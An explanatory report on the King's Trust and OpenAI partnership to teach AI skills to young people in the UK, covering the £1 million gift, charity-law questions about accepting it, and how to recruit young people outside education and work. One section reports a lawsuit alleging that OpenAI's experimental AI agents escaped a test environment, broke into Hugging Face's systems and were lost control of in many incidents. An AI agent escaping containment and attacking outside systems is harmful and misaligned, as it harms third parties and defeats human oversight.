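# The King's Trust and OpenAI partnership to teach AI skills to young people in the UK

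## What The King's Trust and OpenAI agreed

The King's Trust and OpenAI announced a partnership on 16 November 2026 to teach young people in the UK to use artificial intelligence in their jobs. The King's Trust is a British charity that helps young people into education and work, and OpenAI is the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI is giving the charity £1 million and sharing some of its expertise. The partners hope to reach up to 25,000 people over 18 months, until about May 2028, and plan to prioritise young people who are neither working nor studying.

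In the ordinary sense, AI skills for work are the ability to use an AI tool for a task at work, check its output, and know when not to use it. An office junior shows some of these skills by asking a chatbot to draft a letter to a customer and noticing that the draft gets the refund policy wrong. The Trust is still consulting on which of these skills to teach.

### The target and the priority group

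Officials and charities call the priority group NEET, short for "not in education, employment or training". In UK statistics the term usually covers people aged 16 to 24, and the Office for National Statistics puts the number of NEET people in that age group at about one million, as Education Today reported in *Government launches Early Careers Jobs Alliance and AI bootcamps*. Some are unemployed, meaning they are looking for a job and could start one. Others are economically inactive, meaning they are not looking for a job or could not start one, for instance because they are ill or look after a relative. The Trust's courses for jobseekers are open to people up to the age of 30, so a jobless 27-year-old could join one despite falling outside the usual NEET figures.

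Alan Milburn, a former health secretary who spent a year reviewing young people and work for the government, objects to the term NEET in his foreword to *From a Welfare State to a Working State* (2026). The Department for Work and Pensions published it the day after the partnership's launch. Milburn thinks the term too easily becomes a label, though he grants that it may be a useful administrative description. A young woman he met told him that people like her were "desperate for education, employment and training".

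OpenAI wrote that the programme "aims to support up to 25,000 young people over the next 18 months", prioritising those who are NEET. The figure is a goal with no minimum, so a programme that ended with 9,000 trainees would still be within its terms. NEET young people have priority, but no share of the places is reserved for them. If few came forward, the Trust could offer the remaining places to students or people with jobs and still keep to the published wording.

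An "up to" target is not unusual. When the charity took its present name in 2024, it announced a grant from Adobe to help "up to 1,000" young people with digital and creative skills, as FE News reported in *The King's Trust announces Adobe Partnership*. A charity cannot know in advance how many people will turn up, and a donor that insisted on a guaranteed number would push it towards whoever is easiest to recruit. Still, the figure of 25,000 repeated in headlines is the most the partners hope to reach.

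"Support" also covers very different amounts of help. In its annual accounts, the Trust uses the word for a teenager who spends 12 weeks on a full-time course, a jobseeker who attends for five days, and someone who receives a small grant towards childcare or tools. All three may be getting the right help, but a total of 25,000 people supported would not show how many hours of teaching they had or how many finished a course.

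### The charity

Charles III, then Prince of Wales, founded the charity in 1976 as The Prince's Trust. By 2001 it was helping 25,000 young people a year, according to *50 Years of The King's Trust* (2026), an anniversary page on the royal family's website. It now hopes to reach the same number with AI training alone in a year and a half. It has supported more than 1.3 million people in the UK since it began, or about 1.5 million including those supported by its sister charities abroad. The partnership falls in the charity's 50th year, which the partners emphasised when they announced it.

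The Trust supported 68,370 young people in the UK in the year to March 2026, according to The King's Trust Group's *2025/26 Group Impact Report* (2026). Most of the people it helps are still at school. Across the whole group, including its work abroad, 73% were aged 11 to 17, 20% were 18 to 24 and 7% were 25 to 30.

A finer breakdown for the UK comes from the year before. The King's Trust (2025), in its *Group Annual Report and Accounts 2024/25*, sorts its programmes into education (for ages 11 to 19), employability (16 to 30) and enterprise (18 to 30). The main ones were these:

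| Programme | What it offers | Young people, 2024/25 |
|---|---|---|
| Achieve (education) | Modular lessons on subjects such as teamwork, managing money and writing a CV | 44,437 |
| Team (employability) | 12 weeks and at least 420 hours, with outdoor activities, work experience and a community project | 5,818 |
| Get a Job (employability) | Training and experience for entry-level jobs, run with employers and training providers | 2,658 |
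| Development Awards (employability) | Small grants for costs such as course fees, childcare or equipment | 2,006 |
| Get Into (employability) | 3 to 12 weeks of training in one sector, then up to nine months of follow-up | 1,845 |
| Get Started (employability) | A five-day course to build confidence, through arts or sport for example | 1,430 |
| Explore (employability) | About 80 hours over three months, in groups and one to one | 929 |
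| Enterprise | Training, mentoring and money for people starting a business | 2,377 |

The charity is best known for its enterprise programme, which came with 1,444 grants worth a total of £2.1 million in 2024/25. The employability rows are more relevant to this partnership, though, because it gives priority to people outside education and work. Those rows add up to 14,686 people. The target of 25,000 people over 18 months averages roughly 16,700 a year, which is more than all of the Trust's employability programmes reached together.

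If the 25,000 are all to be new recruits, the Trust has to more than double this side of its work. If it adds AI lessons to courses it already runs, many of the 25,000 would have come to it anyway, and the programme changes what they learn more than how many people the charity reaches. The Group wrote in its impact report that it was "introducing AI-related and digital literacy skills development into our programmes", which suggests the second approach. A mixture of the two seems most likely.

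The charity's finances have been unsteady. The Charity Commission's *Financial history* of the Trust records an income of £63.86 million and spending of £62.97 million in the year to 31 March 2025. In each of the two previous years, the Trust spent at least £11 million more than it received. Its income from government grants fell from £49.59 million in 2021/22 to £7.18 million in 2024/25. The Trust says public money shrank when a domestic fund replaced European funding. It cut staff and changed how it operates, and it acknowledged that this reduced the number of young people it could help. Its employability programmes had reached 20,316 people in 2023/24. The £1 million is welcome, but it equals only about 1.6% of the Trust's income for 2024/25.

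### What each side contributes

OpenAI, one of the leading developers of AI models, opened its first office outside the United States in London in 2023 (Vucic, *OpenAI Bets Big on Britain*, 2025). In July 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, signed a memorandum of understanding with Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary. OpenAI (2025) presented the agreement as a way to speed up the country's adoption of AI.

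The fullest independent account of the deal is Lake's (2026) *OpenAI commits £1 million to The King's Trust to build AI skills*, published by UK Fundraising, a news site for charity fundraisers. OpenAI is contributing the £1 million and "AI expertise", which could mean staff time, lesson materials or advice on what a qualification should test. These would give the company quite different degrees of influence over what trainees learn. Lake also mentions the free lessons OpenAI publishes through its OpenAI Academy, but does not report that the Trust will use them.

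The Trust is responsible for nearly everything else. It is asking employers, AI specialists and young people which skills a workplace needs once AI is part of everyday work, and how to fit those skills in with its existing employability support. It will combine practical AI skills with recognised learning and work-related experience. It also plans to launch what the partners call a wider programme of nationally recognised AI qualifications "in the coming months".

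OpenAI describes the partnership as part of the "wider" qualifications programme, so the link between the donation and the qualifications is looser than some coverage suggests. *OpenAI Backs UK Youth AI Training With £1 Million Donation* (EconoTimes, 2026) described an 18-month programme that pairs lessons with qualifications, which could suggest that every trainee will leave with a certificate. Some trainees may work towards a qualification while others take only a short course. The Trust already has some of what it needs to offer qualifications. The qualifications regulators in the UK's nations recognise it, and pupils on Achieve can count some of their lessons towards optional qualifications.

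Other technology companies are also involved. Lake notes a £1.2 million grant for the Trust's AI skills work from Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, which is more than OpenAI is giving. In Northern Ireland, the Trust works with the accountancy firm EY and the business network Business in the Community Northern Ireland to guide NEET young people towards careers that use AI, through an EY course on AI that Microsoft accredits. The network described the scheme in *New partnership to help young people unlock skills for the future*. Because several donors fund similar lessons, it may become hard to tell which trainees OpenAI's money paid for, and two donors could each count the same person.

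### What the partners said

Tom Duff Gordon, OpenAI's head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, argued that the AI economy should give "a real foothold" to young people who are neither studying nor working, as Lake reported. Jonathan Townsend, the Trust's UK chief executive, said the charity wants "young people to shape the future, not be shaped by it."

Townsend's remark fits a position the charity had taken before OpenAI's donation. Tom Ilube, who chairs its trustees, wrote in the 2024/25 annual report that AI would reshape industries and that the Trust would prepare young people for it. In research published in October 2025, the Trust found that AI was likely to transform over half of the jobs young people in the UK hold, and that one young person in five had changed career plans because of AI.

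Milburn also welcomed the partnership, but cautiously. He expects AI to cause upheaval as well as open up new chances, and he wants the young to share fairly in the gains without being harmed. He spoke before his final report came out, and his welcome was not a finding of his review.

The partners also pointed to demand, citing a survey by The Open University in which 68% of 1,000 NEET people aged 16 to 24 said they would be willing to train or learn new skills to improve their job prospects. This is encouraging, but expressing willingness in a survey takes much less effort than attending a course, and the figure is for training in general rather than AI skills in particular.

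### What they had not disclosed by early December

When Lake's article appeared on 2 December 2026, neither organisation had named the qualifications or explained how the Trust would allocate the donation.

Without the qualifications' names, nobody outside the partnership can look up their level, their study hours, or whether an official regulator such as Ofqual in England oversees them. The description "nationally recognised" does not specify any of these details. An employer would want to know whether a certificate required an afternoon online or a term of supervised work.

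Without a budget breakdown, it is unclear what the £1 million will pay for. It might go towards tutors, finding and keeping trainees who have been out of education for years, certification fees, or designing a course that other donors then pay to run. If the full 25,000 people take part, it comes to £40 each. How much training that can provide depends on whether it has to cover a person's whole course or only an AI module added to a course with other funding.

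Time is also a constraint. The 18 months began with the announcement, when the Trust was still asking employers what to teach and had not yet launched the qualifications. If the first qualifications were ready in April 2027, about 13 months would remain to recruit and teach up to 25,000 people.

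## Accepting money and expertise from an AI company

Before the Trust could spend any of OpenAI's money, its trustees, who are legally responsible for running the charity, had to decide whether taking it was good for the charity. Trustees must act in the charity's best interests and further its purpose, which here is helping young people. They must set aside their personal feelings about AI companies, whether good or bad.

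### How trustees decide on a gift

The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, expects trustees to accept most donations. Orlando Fraser, then its chair, said in *New guidance for charities facing decisions about donations* (2024) that they should accept "unless there is very good reason not to". Trustees with doubts compare the risks of accepting with the risks of refusing, and consider how likely and serious each is. The charity might lose supporters if it accepts, or be unable to run a service without the money. Trustees should also look for ways to make a risky gift safer, such as negotiating its terms.

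Trustees must turn down money from an illegal source, money the donor does not own, and gifts from someone who lacks the mental capacity to make them, according to *Returning and refusing donations guidance published this morning* (2024), by the law firm Mills & Reeve. They may also refuse a gift that falls outside the charity's purposes, costs more than it is worth, or is likely to bring a legal claim. Two further grounds are more relevant to OpenAI. A gift may come with conditions so severe that the charity would lose its independence, or it may create an unacceptable level of "private benefit", meaning an advantage to someone the charity does not exist to help.

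Some private benefit is allowed if it is incidental. If the Trust picked ChatGPT for a lesson because it suited the lesson, and a trainee later paid for a subscription, OpenAI's gain would probably be incidental. The choice would be much harder to defend if OpenAI had made using ChatGPT a condition of the gift and the tutors thought another tool would work better.

The code of practice in the Fundraising Regulator's *Responsibilities of those who govern charitable institutions* also requires charities to research a donor before accepting a gift, in proportion to the gift's size and nature. A gift of £1 million from a company as much in the news as OpenAI calls for more than a quick search. The Commission does not normally review such decisions. However, Civil Society's *‘Your starting point is to accept donations,’ Commission tells charities* (2024) reported that the Commission may step in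 if trustees cannot show that they weighed the relevant factors and reached a reasonable conclusion, so good minutes are worth keeping.

### What kind of gift this is

Trustees can spend an unrestricted gift on anything that furthers the charity's purposes. The law firm Foot Anstey's *Restricted funds* explains that they must spend a restricted gift as the donor specified, for instance on one project or in one part of the country. In a commercial arrangement, by contrast, the company is selling something. "Commercial participator" is the legal term for a business that promotes its goods or services by promising to contribute to a charity. The Fundraising Regulator gives the example of an author who donates £1 for every book sold.

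OpenAI's gift looks like a restricted donation. OpenAI announced it as a donation "to support this work", meaning the AI skills programme, so the Trust could presumably spend it only on that programme. OpenAI does not appear to be a commercial participator, since it has not promised the Trust a share of any sales. If it advertised that part of every ChatGPT subscription went to the charity, it would need a written contract with the Trust and would have to tell customers how much the Trust received.

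It is unclear how tight the restriction is. The Trust could change its plans after hearing from employers if the gift were for "AI skills for young people", but not if it were for one named qualification. Under the fundraising code, a charity that later wants to loosen a restriction should take advice from a lawyer or regulator before changing the gift's purpose, even if the donor has agreed.

The partners have not published their agreement, so outsiders cannot tell what, if anything, OpenAI gets in return. It is also unclear whether OpenAI may use the Trust's logo in advertising, who will own lessons that OpenAI's staff help to write, or whether the £1 million arrives all at once. A charity may give donors benefits that are appropriate and in proportion to the gift. If the benefits are large enough, the tax authorities may treat the donation as a payment for services and charge VAT on it.

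### What OpenAI stands to gain

OpenAI may sincerely want to help young people find work, but it also has business reasons to pay for this, including gaining future customers. In 2025 it counted the UK among its top three markets for paying subscribers. Sales to the trainees would bring in little, though. If all 25,000 places were filled and one trainee in ten went on to pay £20 a month for a year, OpenAI would take in £600,000, which is less than it gave. It would gain more if trainees brought the habit of using ChatGPT to work.

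Another reason for the gift is OpenAI's standing with the British government. In a memorandum of understanding signed in July 2025, the company and the government made non-binding commitments to explore using AI in government and business, building infrastructure such as data centres, and sharing technical information with the government's AI Security Institute. Officials already use OpenAI's models in several tools, including one that sorts public responses to consultations. Youth training is not among the areas in the memorandum, but the gift gives ministers a popular reason to speak well of a company they may be buying from or regulating.

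The Trust is a useful partner for that purpose. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, spoke at its Manchester centre a month before the launch. He opened by saying he had a message from the King, according to the transcript, *PM remarks at the King’s Trust Centre* (2026). Nothing made public suggests that OpenAI asked the government for anything in return for the donation.

OpenAI's most valuable gain might be a say in what "AI skills" come to mean. The Trust plans nationally recognised qualifications, and employers and colleges may copy whatever those qualifications test. Because OpenAI sells a chatbot, it has more interest in a syllabus that is mostly about getting more out of chatbots than in one that spends time on when not to use them. Its advisers could favour the first kind without acting in bad faith, since people who build a tool tend to see uses for it everywhere.

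### OpenAI's other education deals

OpenAI has been more forthcoming about some of its American deals. In July 2025 it joined the American Federation of Teachers, a trade union, in founding an academy to train 400,000 schoolteachers in AI over five years. OpenAI's *Working with 400,000 teachers to shape the future of AI in schools* (2025) puts the company's contribution at $10 million, made up of $8 million in funding and $2 million in help such as engineering support and computing access. That comes to $25 per teacher if the academy meets its target. Teachers and course developers also get priority access to OpenAI's technology and credits for building classroom tools with it. Microsoft and Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, also support the academy, which should make it harder for one company to dominate the lessons.

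The deal with CodeAI, an American computing education charity formerly called Code.org, is vaguer about money and more closely linked to a product. Neither partner disclosed a sum. The one-year deal began on 18 August 2026, the day OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. OpenAI's experts will advise on a free high school course, mentor students in a contest and help run the Hour of AI, an introductory lesson for millions of pupils.

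OpenAI and CodeAI also agreed to set up a joint council of experts on child development, youth policy and learning. OpenAI's *Partnering with CodeAI to prepare the first AI generation* (2026) lists "helping to shape the future development of ChatGPT for Teens" as part of the council's role. CodeAI's *Partnering with OpenAI to Prepare the First AI Generation* (2026) uses almost the same wording but leaves out that phrase. The arrangement may be a good one, since child development experts could well make the product safer. But a parent who read only the charity's version would not know that the council was also advising on a commercial product.

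The largest sum went to students in the state of Georgia, where OpenAI plans a $20 billion data centre that has drawn local protests. Armesto (2026) reported in *OpenAI pledges $71 million for Georgia college students to use AI platform* that OpenAI had pledged $71 million there. The pledge is a $100 credit for each college student to spend on Codex, OpenAI's tool for building software. The credits cost OpenAI nothing if students never use them, and students can't spend them on a competitor's products.

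The Trust has done better than that in one respect, because it is getting money. A youth charity can pay a tutor or a trainee's bus fare with £1 million in cash, but not with £1 million of credits.

### Arguments for and against the gift

One reason to accept is that the Trust needs money after a fall in its government grants. It also lacks people who know AI models well. The models change every few months, so a lesson on what chatbots get wrong can be out of date before a printed workbook reaches the classroom. OpenAI's staff could warn the Trust of such changes early. If the Trust refused, many young people would still use ChatGPT, with nobody to show them how to check its answers.

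Training paid for by one AI company may favour that company's products, even if no rule requires it. A tutor who has free ChatGPT accounts and a helpful contact at OpenAI has little reason to prepare a lesson on a rival product. Trainees could then start work for an employer that uses Microsoft's or Google's tools. Much of what they had learned would still apply, but they might be less confident in it than their certificate implied.

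Critics could also object that OpenAI is getting a lot of publicity for its money. For £1 million, its name appears beside a royal charity in its 50th year, a target of 25,000 young people and a set of national qualifications. OpenAI's pledge in Georgia was around 50 times as large at face value. The government's guidance on working with companies, *Charities*, describes a charity's name as a valuable asset from which a company "could profit greatly". This objection seems a better argument for asking OpenAI for more money or stricter terms than for turning it away.

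The risk to the Trust's reputation is harder to quantify. In 2016 newspapers reported that Age UK, a charity for older people, was receiving about £6 million a year from the energy company E.ON to promote a tariff under the charity's name. The tariff was rarely the cheapest that E.ON offered. The energy regulator found no breach of its sales rules, but the Charity Commission's *Age UK* (2016) criticised the charity for not reviewing the deal often enough and for failing to make clear to customers that it earned a fee. The Commission wrote that an older person "may very well not understand that the context of the endorsement is commercial".

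The comparison is imperfect because the Trust is not selling ChatGPT, but trainees are also likely to assume that a tool their charity introduces is the best one for them. Like an energy tariff, an AI tool that was a good choice at the start can be a poor one a year later. If the Trust uses ChatGPT in lessons, it should tell trainees who is paying and check at least every few months that the tool is still a good choice.

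No published criticism of the partnership itself had been found by early December 2026. Lake quoted only people who welcomed it, and suggested that other charities approaching technology companies might study how it combines money with expertise. The lack of criticism is weak evidence that the deal is sound, because the partners have disclosed few of the terms a critic would want to examine.

### The California lawsuit

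On the day of the launch, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over a cyberattack in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction. OpenAI has acknowledged that the agents got out of an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face said the intrusion reached five customer datasets.

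Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about safety. He also alleges that the company told investigators it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). He wants a court to order changes, fine each of the two OpenAI bodies he is suing $2,500 per violation, and take away any profits from the alleged conduct. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singled the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The spokesperson added that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports on what happened. No court has ruled on the allegations.

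Trustees may not have known that a lawsuit was coming that day, but anyone researching OpenAI in October would have found that it was in legal trouble. The company had disclosed the attack in July, and Bonta had announced his investigation in September.

None of this obliges the Trust to refuse the money. The allegations are about how OpenAI tests its models and describes its safety record, and Bonta does not claim that the £1 million came from a crime. Waiting for a verdict would be impractical, because the case could easily outlast an 18-month programme. Refusing every company that faces an unproven claim would also rule out most large companies as donors.

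The suit should still affect how the Trust works with OpenAI. Trainees will need to learn how far they can trust AI systems, and a state is accusing the donor of misleading people about this. The Trust would be sensible to have someone independent write or check any lesson on AI safety. The trustees should also prepare a public explanation of why they accepted the gift. They should decide in advance what would make them reconsider, which would obviously include a court finding that OpenAI had deceived the public, but probably not a week of bad headlines.

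### Terms that would protect the Trust

Most of the risks above depend on the agreement's terms. The partners have not published these, so the Trust may already have secured all of the following terms.

The Trust should have the final say on what its tutors teach and what any qualification tests. OpenAI's staff could suggest material and correct technical mistakes, but should not be able to veto a lesson, even one on ChatGPT's failings. The Trust should also own the finished materials, or at least have a permanent right to use and change them, so it can keep using them to teach after the partnership ends.

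The agreement should let tutors teach with any company's products. The Trust already has some protection against depending on one company, because Google.org also funds its AI work and its Northern Ireland scheme uses a Microsoft-accredited course. But a trainee usually takes only one of the three courses, so if each course favours a different company, the trainee's teaching still isn't neutral. A better test is whether each trainee tries the same task, such as summarising a long customer complaint, on at least two tools and compares the results.

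The Trust has accepted a single company's technology before. On 8 October 2026, at an event in London attended by the King and Apple's Tim Cook, the Trust and Apple launched Creative Labs, a course for young people who want to work in the creative industries. Apple supplies technology and experts, and WebWire's *Apple and The King’s Trust launch initiative to empower the next generation* gives the course's full title as "Apple x King's Trust Creative Labs". A course like this is easier to justify than an AI course that uses only ChatGPT. Trainees can see from the title whose course it is, and someone who learns to edit film on Apple equipment still learns to edit film. Apple also isn't helping to decide what a national certificate in film editing should test, whereas OpenAI may have that sort of influence over AI skills.

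Someone has to decide whether trainees sign up to ChatGPT themselves or use accounts that the Trust manages, and the trainees' ages complicate the decision. OpenAI automatically moves users to the teenage version if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. The Trust's employability courses start at 16, so trainees on the same course could have different versions, and a 19-year-old could be given the teenage version by mistake. Achieve, the Trust's programme for schools, takes children from the age of 11, and those under 13 are too young even for the teenage version.

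Trainees may share sensitive information with a chatbot. A young man who asks for help explaining a two-year gap in his CV, for example, may mention his depression or a criminal conviction. The Trust should settle beforehand whether OpenAI may keep such conversations, train its models on them or use trainees' contact details for marketing. Under the fundraising code, a charity needs people's consent before it shares their personal data with another organisation. But consent means little if trainees think they will lose their place by refusing, so they should be able to finish the course without opening a personal account. Tutors could also use an invented CV for class exercises.

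The Trust should be able to publish what it finds, including poor results, without OpenAI's approval. OpenAI has supported this principle elsewhere. Four days before the launch, its *Supporting research on AI and children's safety* announced $2 million for such research under a charter that lets researchers control their conclusions and provides for negative findings to be published.

The law firm Muckle LLP warns that a charity cannot easily return a donation once it has accepted it, so it needs to agree any exit clause beforehand. Many museums and universities learned this after accepting gifts from the Sackler family, which became an embarrassment because of the family's links to Purdue Pharma and the opioid crisis. Charities have since grown wary of granting naming rights without a time limit or a right to remove the donor's name, according to the law firm Withers' *Major gifts and new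 Charity Commission guidance*.

For the Trust, a good exit clause would let it end the joint work at short notice and stop OpenAI from using the Trust's name. It would also let the Trust keep what it had already received. Otherwise the Trust might have to take money from its other work with young people to repay what it had spent on tutors. If OpenAI is paying in instalments, the clause should guarantee enough funding for current trainees to finish their course.

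## Reaching young people outside education and work

The Trust has accepted OpenAI's gift and now has to find people to teach. The Office for National Statistics put the number of NEET 16- to 24-year-olds at 959,000 for July to September 2026, which is 12.7% of the age group (*Young people not in education, employment or training (NEET), UK*, 2026). The full 25,000 places would be enough for about 2.6% of them.

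The number of young people who were NEET was higher earlier in the year. The Office for National Statistics put it at about 1.01 million for January to March and 981,000 for April to June, when 25,000 places would have equalled about 2.5% of the group. The fall since then may not be real, because statisticians estimate these numbers from a household survey of about 80,000 people and warn that quarterly changes are usually small enough to be chance. People also move in and out of the group, so well over a million will probably be NEET at some point in the programme's 18 months.

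The pace is more demanding than the share, because the Trust needs about 1,400 starts a month to reach 25,000 people in 18 months, and more than 1,900 if the first courses begin in April 2027. The government is funding eight regional pilots, the Youth Guarantee Trailblazers, to test better ways of reaching and supporting young people who are NEET or at risk of it. The Cambridgeshire and Peterborough pilot helped over 1,000 people in its first year, according to the Combined Authority's *£5 Million Youth Trailblazer Funding Extension Secured After Year-One Success*. The Trust would have to recruit more people than that every month, though the pilot's help included internships and apprenticeships, which take longer to arrange than an AI lesson.

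### Unemployed and economically inactive people

Of the 959,000 young people, 363,000 were unemployed and the other 596,000 (62%) were economically inactive. Business Quarter's *Youth employment challenges persist despite quarterly improvement* (2026) advises recruiters that unemployed people are already looking for work, while inactive people may need extra support before they can start a job or a course.

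Unemployed 20-year-olds read job adverts and may see a jobcentre adviser. The Trust could recruit them with a notice that names the jobs a course leads to, but the course would have to start soon, because they may find work during a three-month wait.

Inactive young people are more likely to hear about the course from someone they already know than from adverts, which they probably don't read. They may also need it to fit around an illness or taking a younger brother to school. In January to March 2026, 70% of inactive NEET young people had never had a job, compared with 52% of unemployed ones, according to Youth Futures Foundation's *NEET Trends Analysis 2026 Q1* (2026). The Foundation also counted a quarter of a million who were inactive because of long-term sickness, twice as many as in 2021.

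### Who they are

The Department for Work and Pensions' *Young People and Work* (2026), the interim report of Alan Milburn's review, was published in May. It reported that 84% of NEET young people wanted a job, education or training, and that 61.6% had never had a job, up from 42% twenty years earlier. About 15% had a degree, and 44% reported a health condition that limited the work they could do.

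The 84% comes from a survey of 417 NEET young people that the review commissioned. If they were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 3.5 percentage points either way. A larger worry is that the survey may have missed some of the least hopeful people, because someone who has stopped answering messages is unlikely to answer a questionnaire.

Milburn relied mainly on government analysis and large household surveys for data on work history, qualifications and health. The 44% figure is based on what young people reported about themselves, and may include conditions that no doctor has diagnosed. It was 26% in 2015, and some of the rise could reflect greater willingness to mention anxiety or depression. But a recruiter still has to plan for a trainee who feels too anxious to enter a room of strangers, with or without a diagnosis.

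About 28% of NEET young women were inactive because they were looking after family or a home, compared with 6% of young men. A course that runs from ten to four and offers no childcare would exclude many of these women.

How long an applicant has been out of work and education may be the most useful thing for the Trust to know about them. Of people who had been NEET for less than a year, 65% were back in work or education the following year, compared with only 25% of those who had been NEET for longer. At least 57% of NEET people with a degree or other higher education qualification had been NEET for less than a year, compared with at least 16% of those with no qualifications.

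Some of the people Milburn met had skills that no employer had recognised. A young woman in Newcastle looked after her blind father and deaf mother, and had also cared for her grandfather and sister. She applied for a paid care job through a national charity, which turned her down. She thought this was because her CV did not show her caring in a form employers recognise. She might well respond to an advert offering help with turning what she already does into a job application, a task chatbots can be good at, whereas one for "AI skills" might mean little to her.

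### Why willingness overstates enrolment

In the Open University survey, 68% were willing to train. This is lower than Milburn's figure of 84%, but his question also covered wanting a job, and someone can want a job without wanting another course.

Many willing people would still never reach a classroom. They might not be able to give up a day, afford the bus fare or face telling a stranger that they struggle with reading. If 68 in every 100 people were willing, and half of those remaining dropped out at each of four steps (hearing about the course, replying, completing the forms and turning up), only about four would start.

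Four in every 100 would be nearly 40,000 people across the UK, which is more than the target. But that calculation assumes half of those willing to take the course hear about it, which is a lot to expect from a £1 million programme. It also assumes that people drop out at random, when those who get through all four steps are likely to be more confident, healthier and more used to filling in forms than those who don't. The Trust could therefore fill its places and still miss many of the people it most wants to help.

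### Finding people and getting referrals

Some NEET young people have no contact with any service. Milburn combined survey and administrative data to estimate that 314,000 people aged 18 to 24 in England were not working, studying or receiving benefits themselves in 2023/24. Councils largely stop tracking young people at 18, and no other organisation takes over.

Not all of these people are hard to reach. Nearly 40% were looking for work or a suitable course, and others were waiting to start one or taking a gap year. An online advert may be enough for them. It would be less useful to the young woman in Belfast who told the review she left school without the GCSEs she needed. She ruled out her local college because too many people there knew her, and nobody told her what to do next, so she "just stayed in the house". Her school could have passed her name to a charity before she left. SQW's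 *Evaluation of Tees Valley's Youth Guarantee Trailblazer* describes a similar effort to track and support 18- and 19-year-olds more closely.

Jobcentres are an easier source of trainees, but they reach only part of the group. The government's earlier Youth Offer, for example, was for people who claimed Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, and were expected to search intensively for work (Department for Work and Pensions, *Summary*, 2024). Around 44% of NEET young people claim no out-of-work benefits. Emily Andrews, policy director at the Learning and Work Institute, a research organisation, wants the government to open employment support to all young people (Vigar, *Responding to the latest NEET data, November 2026*, 2026). Until that happens, a course that depends on jobcentre referrals will mostly recruit people already looking for work.

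Councils know the young people who have been in their care, and youth workers know others whom no official has met. Both are unlikely to refer someone to a course they have not seen, so the Trust could invite them to try a lesson, and later tell them how the person they referred got on. A youth worker who goes along to the first meeting will probably get more people to attend than one who hands out a leaflet.

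The best published evidence on reaching these young people comes from central London, where 12 boroughs run a pilot scheme for people aged 17 to 25 who have been in care. *Evaluation of Central London Forward's Youth Guarantee Trailblazer* (Bronovsky, Price and colleagues, 2026) draws on the boroughs' records and on interviews with 19 of the young people and with staff, employers and others who support them. About 730 people took part, of whom 342 went into education or training and 134 into work. The evaluation recommends placing employment advisers in settings young people already trust, alongside help with housing, mental health and benefits.

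They also wanted advisers to explain clearly how work affects benefits. The Trust will need to explain just as clearly how attending its course affects benefits. This should be on the first leaflet, because claimants who fear losing money may stay away without asking.

### From first contact to the last lesson

Many young people told Milburn that they had applied for dozens or even hundreds of jobs and heard nothing back, or received an automated rejection months later. For them, an online form followed by an automatic email would be a poor introduction, and a chatbot that screens applicants would be worse. A phone call from a named person within a day or two would be better. The Trust could also hold the first session at a youth club or sports ground, since many of those Milburn met had bad memories of classrooms.

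Young people who have agreed to join a course may drop out because of the paperwork. Bronovsky and colleagues recommended removing duplicate checks and sitting down with young people to help them complete their documents. A charity still needs some of this information for safeguarding, and more if the course leads to a qualification, but it doesn't have to ask for everything on the first day.

The cost of travel is the next obstacle. If a return bus journey costs £5, a trainee who comes in twice a week for eight weeks spends £80, which is twice what OpenAI's gift provides per place. In London, help with travel, equipment and interview clothes played a significant part in getting people to join and make progress. The Trust already makes small grants for costs such as equipment and childcare, so it could offer one at sign-up instead of waiting for a trainee to ask.

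Online lessons would save trainees the fare and might suit a parent who can study only after a child's bedtime. But a trainee who has only a phone with limited data could struggle. A chatbot works well enough on a phone, but checking its figures against a spreadsheet is hard on a small screen. The Trust could lend laptops, or open a room with computers for people who have no quiet place at home. Class times also matter. One young man told the review that past racism in his area had made him unwilling to take any job that meant walking in the dark, and he would have to do the same after a winter class that ended at six.

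Keeping young people on a course is at least as hard as recruiting them. A college in Islington told Milburn that almost 30% of its enrolments were people who walked in on enrolment day. Many of them were unsure what they wanted to do, the college said, and many left within six weeks. The Trust could reduce the number who drop out early by offering a short taster session before anyone commits to a full course.

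The London evaluation found that personal, trusting relationships were critical to keeping people involved, and that staff with small caseloads could give more individual help. The researchers advised against fixed time limits and wanted support to continue for people who leave and come back. They also found that young people highly valued paid placements and places reserved for them, and recommended advertising paid placements to attract participants. The Trust has promised work-related experience, but the published plan does not mention pay. Young people who support themselves may have to choose warehouse shifts over an unpaid course.

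This evidence has limits. Care leavers often have less family support than other NEET young people, so some trainees will need less help than the Londoners did. People who disappear after a week are also hard to interview, so it is difficult to learn why they left. The government planned to start a national evaluation of the trailblazers in December 2025 and publish interim findings within two years, according to a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Employment Schemes*. More than half of the Trust's 18 months could be over before those findings are published.

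Small caseloads also make it hard to reach the target of 25,000. If one worker can look after 30 trainees for three months at a time, she can support 180 over 18 months, and the Trust would need about 140 workers. If three trainees in ten left early, the Trust would have to enrol almost 36,000 people, or nearly 2,000 a month, for 25,000 to finish.

### How the target could favour the easiest recruits

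A manager who is behind on a headcount target will look for people who are quick to find and likely to turn up. Even if she isn't cynical, she may phone the college that always sends 20 students before she phones the hostel that might send one.

An easy way for the Trust to reach 25,000 young people would be to give a single AI lesson to pupils on Achieve, its programme for schools. In 2024/25, 56% of Achieve's participants would have been enough. The lesson might be good for the pupils, and the announcement would not forbid it, but few of them would be NEET. There is no sign that the Trust plans this.

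A course that recruited only NEET people would still tend to favour recent graduates and people who had just left a job, because they are easier to recruit than those who have been at home for three years. They also make a course's results look better. At national rates, about 65 of every 100 people who had been NEET for less than a year would be back in work or education a year later, compared with 25 of every 100 who had been NEET for longer. A course that raised the second figure to 40 would do a lot of good, but its results would still look worse than those of a course that recruited only the first group and had no effect on them.

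Enrolment data would show this drift well before any job results were available. The table lists national figures from the Office for National Statistics and Milburn's interim report beside the pattern to watch for.

| Characteristic | Share of NEET young people | Warning sign among trainees |
|---|---|---|
| Economically inactive | 62% | Most were already looking for work |
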